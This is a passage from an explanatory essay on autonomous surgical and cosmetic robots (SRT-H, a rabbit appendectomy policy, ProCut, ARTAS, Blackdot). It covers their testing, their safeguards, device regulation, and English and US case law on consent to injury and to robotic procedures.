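This makes the specification hard to inspect. A surgeon can see when a cutting plan for ROBODOC or AquaBeam runs too close to something important, but can't check the millions of numbers in a trained network that way. People mostly have to judge the policy by what it does to test tissue.

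### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to do part of a gallbladder removal. Two tubes, a duct and an artery, connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The robot has to grip the gallbladder, clip both tubes and cut each tube between its clips. The team divided this work into 17 steps.

The training recordings came from 34 gallbladders already removed from pigs, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) count 16,506 recordings totaling about 18 hours, an average of about four seconds each.

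SRT-H has two levels. Every three seconds, a planner processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that surgeons put inside the body. It generates an instruction in plain English for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. It also outputs a flag that determines which of the two to use. A second network turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement.

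Errors in imitation tend to build up because a small mistake can put the robot in a position the recordings don't cover, where its next mistake is likely to be larger. The team therefore also recorded recoveries. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the person at the controls deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned a gripper, then showed how to recover and finish the step.

A long procedure makes recovery more important. If each of 17 steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only

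0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42

of the time. Getting the whole sequence right nine times in ten would take a success rate of about 99.4% per step.

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not trained on. ZME Science reports that the system corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one.

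The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot presumably succeeded anyway because a wrong correction does little damage and the planner can issue another one three seconds later. Retrying works when a gripper misses its target, but it can't undo a cut to the wrong tube, so the planner has to correct the scissors before they close.

Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a fairly high failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20.

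Axel Krieger, the study's senior author, called it "really a full procedure", but the robot did only the clipping and cutting. People reloaded the clips and changed the tools. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were smoother. For that comparison, the team modified the instruments so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue without clipping or cutting it, which means the test did not measure who cuts better.

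The removed organs did not breathe or bleed. The policy still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood, but dye doesn't keep welling up from a cut vessel as blood does. The instructions also identify the tubes by position, as "left tube" and "right tube", which is enough when both are supposed to be cut. In a patient, the surgeon must also confirm that neither tube is the common bile duct, which carries bile to the gut and has to stay intact.

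### An appendectomy in live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul reported using a learned policy on living animals. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments to record how the instruments turned, tilted, moved in and out, and opened their jaws. They also recorded the foot pedal that turns on electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with heat from an electric current.

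The surgeon made 849 usable recordings on four live rabbits, 135 minutes in all. Most were rehearsals in which the surgeon pressed the pedal with no current flowing, because an appendix can be cut off only once. Each rabbit had one final recording with the current on, so at most four of the 849 show a real cut. The policy therefore learned when to burn tissue almost entirely from rehearsals.

The researchers then tried the policy once on each of four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the robot and pressed a key to signal each phase: approach and grasp, lift, approach for the cut, and cut. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

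| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendectomy completed by the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | – |
| Time the policy fired the current | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | – |

With the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm started in an awkward position, and a joint-limit check stopped the robot before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up without visible abnormalities.

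The success rate again depends on whether one counts the whole system, which succeeded in three of four animals, or only the policy, which succeeded in all three animals in which it moved the robot. Neither figure means much yet, because even a policy that failed 60% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time.

Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. The policy generated the movements and the requests for current, but the system relied heavily on the surgeon's keypresses, which signaled the phase, including when to cut. The team had trained another program to recognize the phase from the video, but with the endoscope used on the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among four phases.

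### Closer imitation, worse behavior

The Seoul team's simulations give the best evidence that resembling a surgeon is a poor measure of safety. The team tested 31 versions of the policy 16 times each on a simulated appendix. A run counted as a violation if the instrument strayed more than 10 mm from the point where it entered the body, which happens when the robot pushes hard on tissue or drives the tool into something. A full approach meant lifting the appendix, reaching the site and closing the jaw on tissue without a violation.

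Some versions differed only in how much of a ready-made image network the team retrained on the surgical recordings:

| Blocks of the image network retrained | Average error in predicting the surgeon's movements | Runs with a violation | Runs with a full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

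As the imitation error fell, violations rose from 1 in 16 runs to 11 in 16. The error is measured on recorded images, in which the surgeon makes every movement. In a live run, the policy's own movements determine what the camera shows next, and a version that fits the recordings slightly better may be much worse at handling its own mistakes.

Timing errors had a similar effect. The depth sensor lagged about a third of a second behind the sensors for the instrument's angle. When the team trained the policy on recordings without correcting this lag, the policy reproduced the faulty recordings more accurately, and imitation error fell from 0.148 to 0.138. But successful lifts dropped from 81% of runs to 19%.

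The researchers chose the version with the most full approaches, even though it had violations in 19% of its simulated runs. They could not choose by violation rate alone because, as they point out, a policy that does nothing never has a violation. The version with no retraining had the lowest violation rate in the table, but in the simulator its jaw never closed on tissue. Blood-drawing robots involve much the same trade-off.

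Before using the policy on live rabbits, the team tested it on recordings held back from training. The team allowed error rates of up to 5% for firing the current when the surgeon had not, and up to 30% for failing to fire when the surgeon had. The policy's rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. The limits reflect a judgment that an unwanted burn is much worse than a missed one. The researchers used this judgment to accept or reject a finished policy, but did not include it in the training objective.

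### Unfamiliar tissue

A learned policy produces a movement for any image, even one unlike anything in its training. To measure how badly policies can perform on unfamiliar images, Chen and colleagues recorded demonstrations on practice materials, then tested the policies on animal tissue. The two tasks were to pick up a surgical needle and to cut a clipped tube next to the gallbladder without injuring anything else. The table gives successes out of 20 for the simplest of their three networks.

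| Task and training | Practice material | Pig tissue | Harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle: 500 practice recordings | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Needle: 1,000 practice recordings | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Needle: 500 practice recordings, 500 surgical videos | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| Cutting: 700 practice recordings | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Cutting: 700 practice recordings, 700 surgical videos | 17 | 14 | 10 |

The harder case was chicken breast with fake blood for the needle, and gallbladders with unusual or only partly exposed anatomy for the cutting.

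Doubling the practice recordings did not improve the policy's performance on pig tissue. Adding surgical videos helped a lot, even though they come without a record of the instruments' movements. The team estimated those movements from the images, with an average position error of 9.5 mm for the scissors. That error would be far too large in a cut, but it matters less in training because the policy learns from the change in position between frames, which cancels any constant error. Even rough estimates were useful, since the policy succeeded on pig tissue in only 2 of 20 tries when it trained on the same needle videos with every movement set to zero.

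The recovery in the cutting task is less impressive than it looks. The videos for that task came from the SRT-H project and showed gallbladders removed from pigs, the same kind of tissue used in the test. The unusual gallbladders are a better test of unfamiliar anatomy, and the policy with video succeeded on them half the time.

Policies trained only on practice materials often misjudged depth or went toward the wrong tube. The researchers counted a trial as a failure if they stopped it by hand because the robot seemed likely to damage tissue, or if the robot ran out of time after 40 seconds. For a patient, the first kind of failure could mean a severed bile duct, while the second would mean a delay. The number of manual stops would therefore be much more informative about harm than the success rate is.

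Aletta does not attempt a blood draw when it finds no suitable vein, but none of these policies could opt out of a procedure. According to ZME Science, the SRT-H team is considering uncertainty estimates to flag when the robot might be confused. These would help if they were accurate, but a network can assign high confidence to the wrong tube.

### Modeling the cut itself

The robot in *ProCut* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps an explicit model of the cut. A person draws the desired path on the endoscope image, much as a surgeon draws a boundary for AquaBeam, and uses a remotely controlled gripper to pull the tissue tight. The robot then cuts one segment with an electrosurgical tool, works out from the images where the cut actually went, and adjusts the next segment.

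The model represents the tissue as a mesh of springs. A cut is a curve S, and springs close to the curve lose their stiffness:

k(S) = k₀ σ((D − r) / h).

Here k₀ is the normal stiffness, D is the distance from the middle of the spring to the curve, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A spring at distance r has half its normal stiffness, and h sets how gradual the change is. A real cut either severs tissue or leaves it intact, but the smooth change in stiffness lets the software shift the curve gradually until the simulated tissue matches the camera image. The software tries several candidate curves at once in case the first guess is bad.

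The robot tried ten times to cut chicken skin, each time along a path about 5 cm long. Five attempts separated the skin cleanly along the path. In two more, the robot left the cut unfinished but detected this, so it could in principle have gone back. The other three failed outright, two because the software misidentified the tissue in the image and one because it located the cut incorrectly.

ProCut's 50% success rate can't be compared with SRT-H's 100% because the tasks are too different. ProCut's advantage is that its errors are easier to interpret. An engineer can measure how far the estimated cut lies from the drawn path and trace a failure to the image software or to the curve. When a learned policy goes toward the wrong tube, the cause is harder to find because it lies somewhere in the network and its training data.

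The explicit model represents the cut as a line on a thin sheet and leaves out heat, so it can't predict how far a burn will spread sideways or how deep it will go. Liang and colleagues tuned the power by trial and error and tested only on thin, uniform skin. Cutting deeper tissue with blood vessels in it would need a model that can determine when to stop cutting.

### Safeguards around a learned policy

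Because the training objective has no term for harm, researchers put protection around the policy. In the rabbit study, the robot could fire the current only if

- the policy's request exceeded a threshold,
- the policy made the request twice in a row,
- the jaw of the cutting instrument was closed,
- someone had armed the system, and
- an interlock under the operator's control allowed it.

These conditions resemble the checks a blood-drawing robot makes before it inserts a needle, and engineers can test them one by one. The jaw was closed in all 108 measurements taken while the policy was firing. This shows that the closed-jaw condition worked, but it is weak evidence about the policy's own judgment, because the robot would have blocked the current if the jaw had been open.

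Aletta's list requires the vessel to be a vein, but the rabbit robot's list has no requirement about the type of tissue. If the jaw had closed on a loop of bowel, all the automatic conditions could still have been met, and only the surgeon could have objected.

Limits on movement have the same gap. The robot would have stopped if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point. Under the policy, no instrument strayed more than 0.84 mm, and the only readings above 5 mm that day came while a person was controlling the robot remotely. This is a good sign that the policy didn't strain the body wall, but an instrument can pivot perfectly around its entry point and still cut the wrong tissue.

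| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on joints and entry point | Strained tissue, an arm in an impossible position | A smooth movement to the wrong place |
| Conditions for firing the current | Burns from an open jaw or a single stray request | A burn to the wrong tissue in a closed jaw |
| Announcing the next step in words | The wrong choice of step or tube | A correct instruction that the robot carries out badly |
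| Human takeover | Errors the surgeon sees in time | Errors that are hidden or too fast |

The surgeon has to catch whatever the other safeguards miss, and has little time to take over. In the third rabbit, the current was on for 3.2 seconds. If the surgeon had needed one second to notice a mistake and react, nearly a third of the burn would already have happened. The keypress that started the cutting phase was probably a more useful control, because it let the surgeon check the target first.

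SRT-H's plain-English instructions could let a surgeon review a decision before the injury, as a cutting plan does, although they leave out exactly where the blades will close. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs in 2025 that the robot announces what it is about to do, and that a surgeon can reply, for example, that it should clip the duct first. In a real operation, the robot would probably need to wait for an answer before each cut, because a surgeon who only has the option to object could easily be looking at something else.

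### No trials in people yet

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which a learned policy cuts a person. In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) described SRT-H as preclinical in September. The article cited a May review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that found the most advanced demonstrations had used only removed tissue and animals. Humanoid robots operated on pigs in July, but surgeons controlled them remotely.

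Krieger expects studies on live animals to come before any request to test SRT-H in people. The robot also needs smaller hardware, because its wrist cameras don't fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery.

Testing would be a bigger obstacle. To support a claim that the robot cuts the wrong tube less than once in 200 operations, a team would need about 600 operations without such a cut. So far, the robot has been tested on eight gallbladders. Zbinden and colleagues propose doing some of the testing in a simulator that generates video of what would happen after each movement. Its results matched the real robot's well for needle and knot tasks on a practice pad, but the evidence for gallbladders is preliminary. The gallbladder recordings used to train the simulator contain only successes and recoveries, so it has had no examples of a wrong cut to learn from.

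A maker would probably have to repeat much of this testing after each round of training, since small changes in training sharply raised the violation rate in the rabbit team's simulations. Regulators could also require tests on tissue that the robot is supposed to leave alone, as they do for AquaBeam's type of device. For a learned policy, that would mean presenting it with tubes it should not cut and counting its attempted cuts.

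## Cosmetic robots and the limits of consent in criminal law

A surgeon who removes a diseased gallbladder can justify the cuts by the illness they relieve. A tattoo treats no illness, and a hair transplant mainly changes how someone looks, so the main justification for these injuries is that the person wants the result. English criminal law accepts that justification for only some injuries.

### Hair-transplant robots

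Hair grows in follicular units, groups of one to about four hairs. In a transplant, a surgeon or robot punches circular cuts around units at the back of the head, where hair resists male pattern baldness. Staff then pull the units out and implant them further forward. The ARTAS robot has done the punching since 2011, when it received US clearance. Restoration Robotics' *K103428* (2011) supported the company's application by comparing ARTAS with two earlier devices, including the bone-milling robot ROBODOC.

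Cameras measure the position, angle and direction of each unit. According to *Comprehensive Review on Hair Loss and Restorative Techniques*, the robot then picks units at random, which makes the scarring less visible. Newer software also detects sparse areas and avoids them. A single punch does little damage, but too many in one place leave a bald patch, so the robot needs a limit on the total number of punches as well as on each one.

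*Advances in Robotic FUE*, by Bernstein and Wolfeld, describes how the robot punches the skin. A sharp needle about 1 mm wide enters to a depth of about 1 mm, and then a slightly wider, blunt punch rotates as it goes deeper. The robot adjusts its settings automatically as it works, and the doctor can change the depth during the procedure, which is sometimes necessary in scarred skin. The robot pulls its arm back if any part other than the working tip touches the patient. Bernstein and Wolfeld both own shares in the company that developed the robot.

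The needle is probably sharp only near the surface because the robot can't see where the hair goes under the skin. Thuangtong, Anantawilailekha and colleagues, in *Development and evaluation of an integrated image-guided robotic system*, cite measurements in which the buried follicle lies at an angle to the visible hair, 12.8° on average and up to 40°. A needle that follows the visible hair to depth z misses the follicle by

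z tan θ.

For the average angle, that is 0.2 mm at a depth of 1 mm and 0.9 mm at 4 mm. A sharp needle 0.9 mm wide, inserted 4 mm deep, would often cut through the follicle it was supposed to collect.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues measured the damage in 13 men in Shanghai for *A Comparative Study on the Application of Robotic Hair Restoration Technology* (2024). They randomly assigned one side of the back of each man's head to the ARTAS robot and the other to an experienced surgeon with a hand-held punch.

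| | ARTAS | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Hairs cut, as a share of hairs extracted | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Units discarded, as a share of units extracted | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Usable units, as a share of punches | 82.1% | 90.0% |
| One-hair units, as a share of units extracted | 26.9% | 7.7% |

At these rates, the robot makes about 1,220 holes to get 1,000 usable units, and the surgeon makes about 1,110. Zhu and colleagues describe the difference in usable units as not statistically significant, but a paired t-test on their figures for each man gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the robot probably did waste more holes.

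The cause seems to be the choice of units rather than the cutting. A three-hair unit is still usable if one hair is cut, but a one-hair unit isn't, and ARTAS extracted far more one-hair units than the surgeon did. Within each unit size, it discarded a slightly smaller share than the surgeon, and with the surgeon's mix of units it would have discarded only about 5% overall. The robot can't skip all the one-hair units, because surgeons want some for a natural-looking hairline.

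Damage varies a lot between studies. Zhu and colleagues cite two earlier ones, with about 20 patients each, in which ARTAS cut 6.6% and 4.9% of hairs. According to Plastic Surgery Practice, Puncture Robotic, which makes a Chinese competitor called HAIRO, puts that robot's damage rate below 7.5% "under specified conditions". That figure counts damaged units rather than cut hairs, so it isn't directly comparable.

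ARTAS can also implant hair, which the FDA cleared it to do in 2018. In the supporting trial, 30 people each had 140 hairs implanted by the robot in one patch of scalp and 140 by hand in another. After nine months, the robot's patch had gained an average of 83.2 hairs and the manual patch 91.4. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 70. But the company had set a margin of 14 hairs beforehand, so the robot still met the trial's standard for being no worse than the manual method.

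The trial reported no adverse events because the lead investigator classed all the symptoms patients had afterward as expected side effects of a transplant. That is reasonable for a sore scalp, but it means the result depends heavily on what the investigator expected.

Thuangtong and colleagues, at Mahidol University in Thailand, are developing a robot to harvest and implant hair with one mechanism. Their software repeatedly picks three detected hairs at random, takes the second as the target and rules out its neighbors. They recommend harvesting no more than 20–30% of the units in an area. The design includes a force sensor to control depth, but in the tests the needle simply drilled 4 mm into silicone containing nylon threads.

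The needle harvested 25 of 30 threads and implanted 16 of 30. In the 14 failed implantations, 11 threads shifted and three went in too deep. The suction meant to draw each cut thread out of the silicone and into the implanting needle failed in all five tests, so the researchers loaded the threads by hand. The machine therefore hasn't yet completed a transplant by itself, even in silicone.

### Tattooing and injection machines

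Blackdot, a Texas company, makes a fridge-sized tattooing machine. techyes' *This is not a tattoo robot* describes a visit to the company's studio in Austin. The machine builds a picture from small dots of ink. Ink fades if it is too shallow, and spreads and blurs if it is too deep. TechEBlog's *Blackdot AI Tattoo Machine* reports that the machine first makes tiny test dots on the customer's skin and compares them with a database to set the depth for the full design. Customers accept these few extra punctures so that the rest go to the right depth.

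The company says its tattoos hurt less. This is plausible if the punctures are shallower, but confirming it would take an independent comparison. Robot tattooing dates back to at least 2016, when the French studio Appropriate Audiences used an industrial robot to tattoo someone, according to Dezeen's *Blackdot tattoo machine*.

Robots for cosmetic injections are less advanced. Nextmotion's *A new chapter opens in the aesthetic industry* presents LENA, a robotic arm with a 3D camera that injects botulinum toxin at points in a practitioner's treatment plan. The company promises painless injections, which is hard to believe because the robot uses a needle. It had earlier tested the arm on silicone faces and hoped to launch it by spring 2022, but it doesn't seem to have published a trial in people.

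Juvapen Expert, which Aesthetic Medicine's *Juvaplus launches new robotic syringe for toxin injection* (2021) calls a robotic syringe, automates much less. A motor controls the flow of the toxin while a clinician holds the device and decides where to inject. Botulinum toxin works by weakening a muscle for months, which is a larger part of the intended injury than the needle hole. Even a perfectly placed needle can do damage if the dose is too high or the toxin spreads to the muscle that lifts the eyelid.

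| Machine | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ARTAS iX | Harvests and implants hair | On sale |
| HAIRO | Harvests hair | Certified in China; seeking US and EU approval |
| Mahidol robot | Harvests and implants hair | Laboratory tests on silicone |
| Blackdot | Tattoos | In use on customers in studios |
| LENA | Injects botulinum toxin | Announced |
| Juvapen Expert | Controls the flow from a hand-held syringe | Launched in 2021 with a CE mark |

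Venus Concept, which now sells ARTAS iX, still listed it among its products in September 2026. *Technological Integration in Aesthetic Practice*, a 2026 review, found that most cosmetic robots are still in preclinical or early pilot studies and named hair systems among the few on the market.

### Medical devices without a medical purpose

In the United States, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure of the body, even when it doesn't treat a disease. ARTAS, a hair-transplant robot, is a class II device, classified as an instrument for guiding tools to precise positions. Its clearance covers men with male pattern hair loss and straight black or brown hair, and requires a doctor to be in control. Tattooing machines seem to be mostly outside this system. US regulators treat tattoo ink as a cosmetic and leave the practice of tattooing to states and local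 authorities. Whether an automated tattooing machine would count as a medical device appears to be untested.

The EU's MDR defines a medical device by its medical purpose, which would exclude many products that cut, fill or burn the body for the sake of appearance. Annex XVI of the regulation brings six groups of them back in:

1. contact lenses that don't correct sight
2. implants and other products that surgeons insert to change the body's shape
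3. fillers for the skin
4. equipment for removing fat
5. lasers and similar equipment for treating skin or removing hair
6. equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull

The MDR has applied to these groups since June 2023, according to BSI's *MDR Annex XVI* (2024).

Most of the machines in this section are not on the Annex XVI list. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on qualification and classification of Annex XVI products* (2023) excludes tattooing products and piercings. It also gives hair-follicle transfer and micro-needling equipment as examples that don't qualify, because neither fills the skin. The filler group includes prefilled syringes but no powered devices, so a robot that injects filler would not be covered, even though the filler is.

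Annex XVI lists product types that lawmakers thought similar to existing medical devices and doesn't rank injuries by severity, so the results can look odd. For example, a laser that removes tattoos is in class IIb, but the annex doesn't apply to tattoo machines.

A product outside Annex XVI can still be an ordinary medical device if its maker claims a medical purpose, such as treating diagnosed hair loss. It then goes through medical device approval. If the maker claims both a medical and a cosmetic purpose, the product must meet both sets of requirements, and the stricter rule on acceptable risk applies. The rules for the same punch could therefore depend on the purpose its maker claims.

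The test for risk also changes, because a listed product has no medical benefit to weigh against its risks. The MDR requires such a product to present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. A filler needle always carries some risk, so the regulator has to decide how much is acceptable for a result whose value depends on the customer's taste.

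### Three English cases

These rules determine which machines a company may sell. Whether someone may use one to injure a willing customer is a question for criminal law. In England, the main statute is the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, under which the courts distinguish three kinds of injury:

- **Actual bodily harm** interferes with the victim's health or comfort and is more than transient or trifling.
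- **A wound** breaks the whole thickness of the skin.
- **Grievous bodily harm** is really serious harm.

Under this definition, a blood draw or an ear piercing counts as wounding, even though the needle hole is tiny. Neither is a crime, and the three cases below show that consent is only part of the reason.

In *R v Brown* (1993), a group of men had injured one another during sado-masochistic sex. All had consented, and none had suffered really serious harm. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld their convictions by three votes to two. The majority held that consent is no defence to actual bodily harm or wounding unless there is a good reason for the injury, and that sexual pleasure is not one. They worried about infection, violence getting out of hand and young men being drawn in.

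The two dissenting judges gave different reasons. Lord Mustill thought that the case concerned private sexual morality and that the prosecution had not justified bringing the criminal law into it. Lord Slynn would have let adults consent to any injury short of grievous bodily harm. Parliament has since sided with the majority in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which rules out consent as a defence to such injuries when they are inflicted for sexual gratification.

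In *R v Wilson* (1996), a man had branded his initials on his wife's buttocks with a hot knife, at her request. Appeal judges quashed his conviction for causing actual bodily harm. They saw the branding as similar to a tattoo, and held that consensual activity between husband and wife at home was not a proper matter for prosecution.

The defendant in *R v BM* (2018), a Court of Appeal case, was a registered tattooist and piercer in Wolverhampton who also offered "body modification". He had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple, and split a third's tongue with a scalpel, all without anaesthetic. The prosecution accepted that all three had consented. His lawyer argued that the procedures were a natural extension of tattooing and piercing, and that the law should respect the customers' autonomy.

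The court held that consent was no defence. It saw no close analogy with tattooing or piercing and described the work as medical procedures done for no medical reason by someone without medical qualifications. A cosmetic surgeon would have met each customer at least twice, looked for signs of mental illness and given them two weeks to reconsider. The judges thought some people who ask for such procedures are bound to be unwell or vulnerable. They also rejected the argument from autonomy, because although the customer could lawfully have cut off his own ear, his consent didn't make it lawful for someone else to do it. The tattooist later pleaded guilty and received 40 months in prison, according to Kingsley Napley's *Tongue splitting, ear removal and branding* (2019).

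### Categories without a principle

After these cases, the rule looks roughly like this. Let s be how serious the injury is and c the kind of activity. With the person's consent, the injury is lawful if

s is less than actual bodily harm, or c ∈ E,

where E is a list of accepted activities. It includes reasonable surgery, tattooing, piercing, properly organized sport and ritual male circumcision.

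It is hard to explain why those activities are on the list. A boxer may lawfully knock an opponent unconscious and sometimes causes very serious injury, while the men in *Brown* committed crimes by causing less. Lord Mustill concluded that no satisfying account of why boxing is lawful was possible. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, suspected that ear-piercing is lawful only because nobody would think to suggest otherwise. The activities do not even all require consent from the person injured, since parents consent to infant circumcision.

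The Court of Appeal conceded most of this in *BM*, calling the exceptions "at best ad hoc". It found that almost all of them cover activities that either bring a social benefit or would seem unreasonable to criminalise. The second ground comes close to restating the conclusion, and it leaves open whose view of what is reasonable should count, which matters most for unpopular practices.

Walker, in *R v BM*, argues that the court misinterpreted body modification. Once judges classify it as a medical procedure, only the medical exception can make it lawful, and someone without medical qualifications can't use that exception. On this view, that classification decided the case. Foster, writing about the same judgment, recalls the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's principle that sane adults may determine what happens to their own bodies. But Cardozo was dealing with a patient who said she had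 refused an operation, and a right to refuse surgery doesn't obviously include a right to authorize a tattooist to cut.

The outcome in *BM* is easier to defend than the list. Removing an ear is irreversible and risks hearing loss and damage to the nerve that moves the face. Neither dissenting judge in *Brown* would have accepted consent to harm that serious. *Wilson* and *Brown* are harder to reconcile, because a brand is a painful and permanent burn, while some of the injuries in *Brown* healed completely. The court in *Wilson* seems to have given more weight to the marriage and the comparison with tattooing than to the injury.

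### What a robot would need to know

English courts would prosecute the person who used a robot, not the robot. A designer might still want the machine to refuse any injury that consent can't make lawful. Estimating the injury's severity, s, would be the easier part. Depth, width and location give a fair idea of how serious a cut is, although even a shallow cut near the facial nerve can do lasting damage.

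Category c is much harder because the sensors can't measure it. A surgeon removing an ear because of cancer might make the same cut as the one in *BM*. The machine would need information about why the person wants the procedure, who is responsible for it and what qualifications they have. For a tattoo, it would also need the customer's age, since tattooing someone under 18 for non-medical reasons is illegal in the UK. In England, tattooists and their premises must also be registered with the local authority. People would have to supply all of these facts, and the machine could check only some of them against official records.

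Even if a robot split tongues with perfect precision, its owner would face the same legal problem. In *BM*, a consultant surgeon told the court that the ear had been removed "quite well", with a clean edge, but the judges held that the quality of the work made no difference.

A machine could still follow the law without understanding it, by performing only a short list of permitted procedures. This would fit the judgment in *BM* fairly well, since the court told judges not to add new exceptions case by case unless they are closely analogous to an existing one. If even judges should rarely add exceptions, a tattooing machine shouldn't decide that branding is similar enough to tattooing to be permitted.

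An operator can select the wrong procedure from a list, for example by choosing "tattoo" and then loading a pattern designed to leave raised scars. Physical limits for each procedure would help. A tattoo needs only a millimetre or two of depth, so the machine could be built to go no deeper in tattoo mode, whatever pattern the operator loaded.

Physical limits don't protect a customer who is mentally unwell. The surgeon in *BM* would have watched for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. A tattooing machine probably couldn't diagnose the disorder from a booking form, but it could easily enforce the two-week wait, which requires only a clock and the booking date.

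## How patients agree to, refuse and stop a robot's needle

English law lets people consent to a blood draw, but each patient still has to give that consent, however reliably the robot finds a vein. Lawyers and ethicists usually list four requirements. The patient must have capacity, which is the ability to understand and make this particular decision. They must also have the relevant information, choose freely, and be able to change their mind, even after the procedure has begun.

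### An operation the patient had refused

In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff went to New York Hospital with a stomach disorder. Her doctors found a lump and wanted to put her under ether to examine it. She agreed to the examination but, by her account, told them not to operate. A surgeon removed a tumor while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers.

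In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), the Court of Appeals of New York classed operating on a patient without her consent, as the plaintiff alleged, as trespass rather than mere negligence. Negligence requires careless work, but a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault even if the work is good. By the same reasoning, a flawless blood draw wrongs a patient who refused it. The court made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious.

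Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not the hospital's servants. In *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, Lombardo (2025) uses the hospital's archive to show that her testimony was almost certainly true and that officials fought the claim anyway.

By her account, the patient had told the house physician directly that she refused the operation, and one or both of her doctors ordered it anyway. She also told the night nurse repeatedly, but the nurse went off duty before the operation. She told the doctor who gave the ether, and he answered that his only duty was to give the gas. When several people share the work, a refusal can reach someone who doesn't act on it. A robotic blood draw also splits the work among a front desk, a supervisor and a machine. If a patient says no at the desk, the robot will still run when someone presses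 start, so the refusal has to reach that person or block the order.

### What the patient needs to know

Cardozo's opinion in *Schloendorff* required only permission. Historically, consent meant no more than that, according to LSU Law Center's *Defining Consent*. The duty to inform patients developed later, and the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) sets out a demanding version of it. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about the risk. The shoulders got stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities.

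Under the UK Supreme Court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. They must also talk with the patient, because they can't judge whether a risk matters from a percentage alone.

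A small bruise from a blood draw isn't worth discussing for most people, but it may be for someone who bruises badly or once fainted and hit their head. A phlebotomist can find this out by asking. Vitestro, Aletta's maker, told Mesko that practical guidance (on-screen instructions, waiting-room animations and simple educational materials) helps patients more than emotional preparation. That may be true of comfort, but patients who are only shown how to place their arm don't learn that the robot's first stick failed in about one in 18 people it punctured, or that a person could do the draw instead.

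Neither judgment binds Dutch hospitals, but Dutch law separately requires informed consent. Roughly half of US states judge disclosure by what a patient would want to know, and most of the others by what doctors customarily tell patients.

### An offered arm

Few people sign a form for a routine blood draw. The patient holds out an arm, and the phlebotomist takes this as permission, which lawyers call implied consent. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship*, a Massachusetts case from 1891, a ship's surgeon vaccinated a passenger who had stood in line and held up her arm. She later sued, and the court held that the surgeon could rely on her behavior, regardless of her private feelings.

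Holding out an arm is a clear way to agree to a blood draw when a person with a needle is sitting opposite. It is less clear with a robot that can also scan an arm without puncturing it. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Patient Acceptance Evaluation For The Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device* describes a test with a version of Aletta that could not insert a needle, and Vitestro's Dutch trial, ADOPT, had a needle-free phase. A patient who rests an arm in the machine may therefore be agreeing only to a scan, depending on what staff said beforehand.

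Consent to a procedure doesn't always cover a change of operator. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey patient had agreed to kidney surgery by one surgeon, and two others from the same practice operated. The state's supreme court treated such a substitution as battery, even if the operation goes well. Consent to a blood draw is less specific, since a patient who offers an arm normally accepts any competent phlebotomist. But the patient may still care a lot whether a human does the draw. It seems safer not to treat an offered arm as consent to a machine until someone has told the patient that the machine will insert the needle.

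Aletta's start button could give better evidence of consent than a held-out arm. According to the FDA's description, either the patient or the supervisor presses it. A patient who presses it knowing what it does has acted deliberately. If the supervisor presses it, the clinic still has to rely on the held-out arm and whatever the two of them said.

The patient agrees before the robot has chosen a vein, regardless of who presses the button. A patient can watch a phlebotomist choose a vein and object if that vein always fails. Aletta could offer something similar by showing the patient the chosen vein and asking for a second press before tightening the tourniquet. This would add a few seconds to a draw that takes two and a half minutes.

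### Telling patients that the machine acts by itself

Patients can see that Aletta is a machine, but they may not realize that it selects the vein and times the needle's insertion itself, because surgeons control many medical robots directly. It is unsettled whether a clinic has to disclose this separately.

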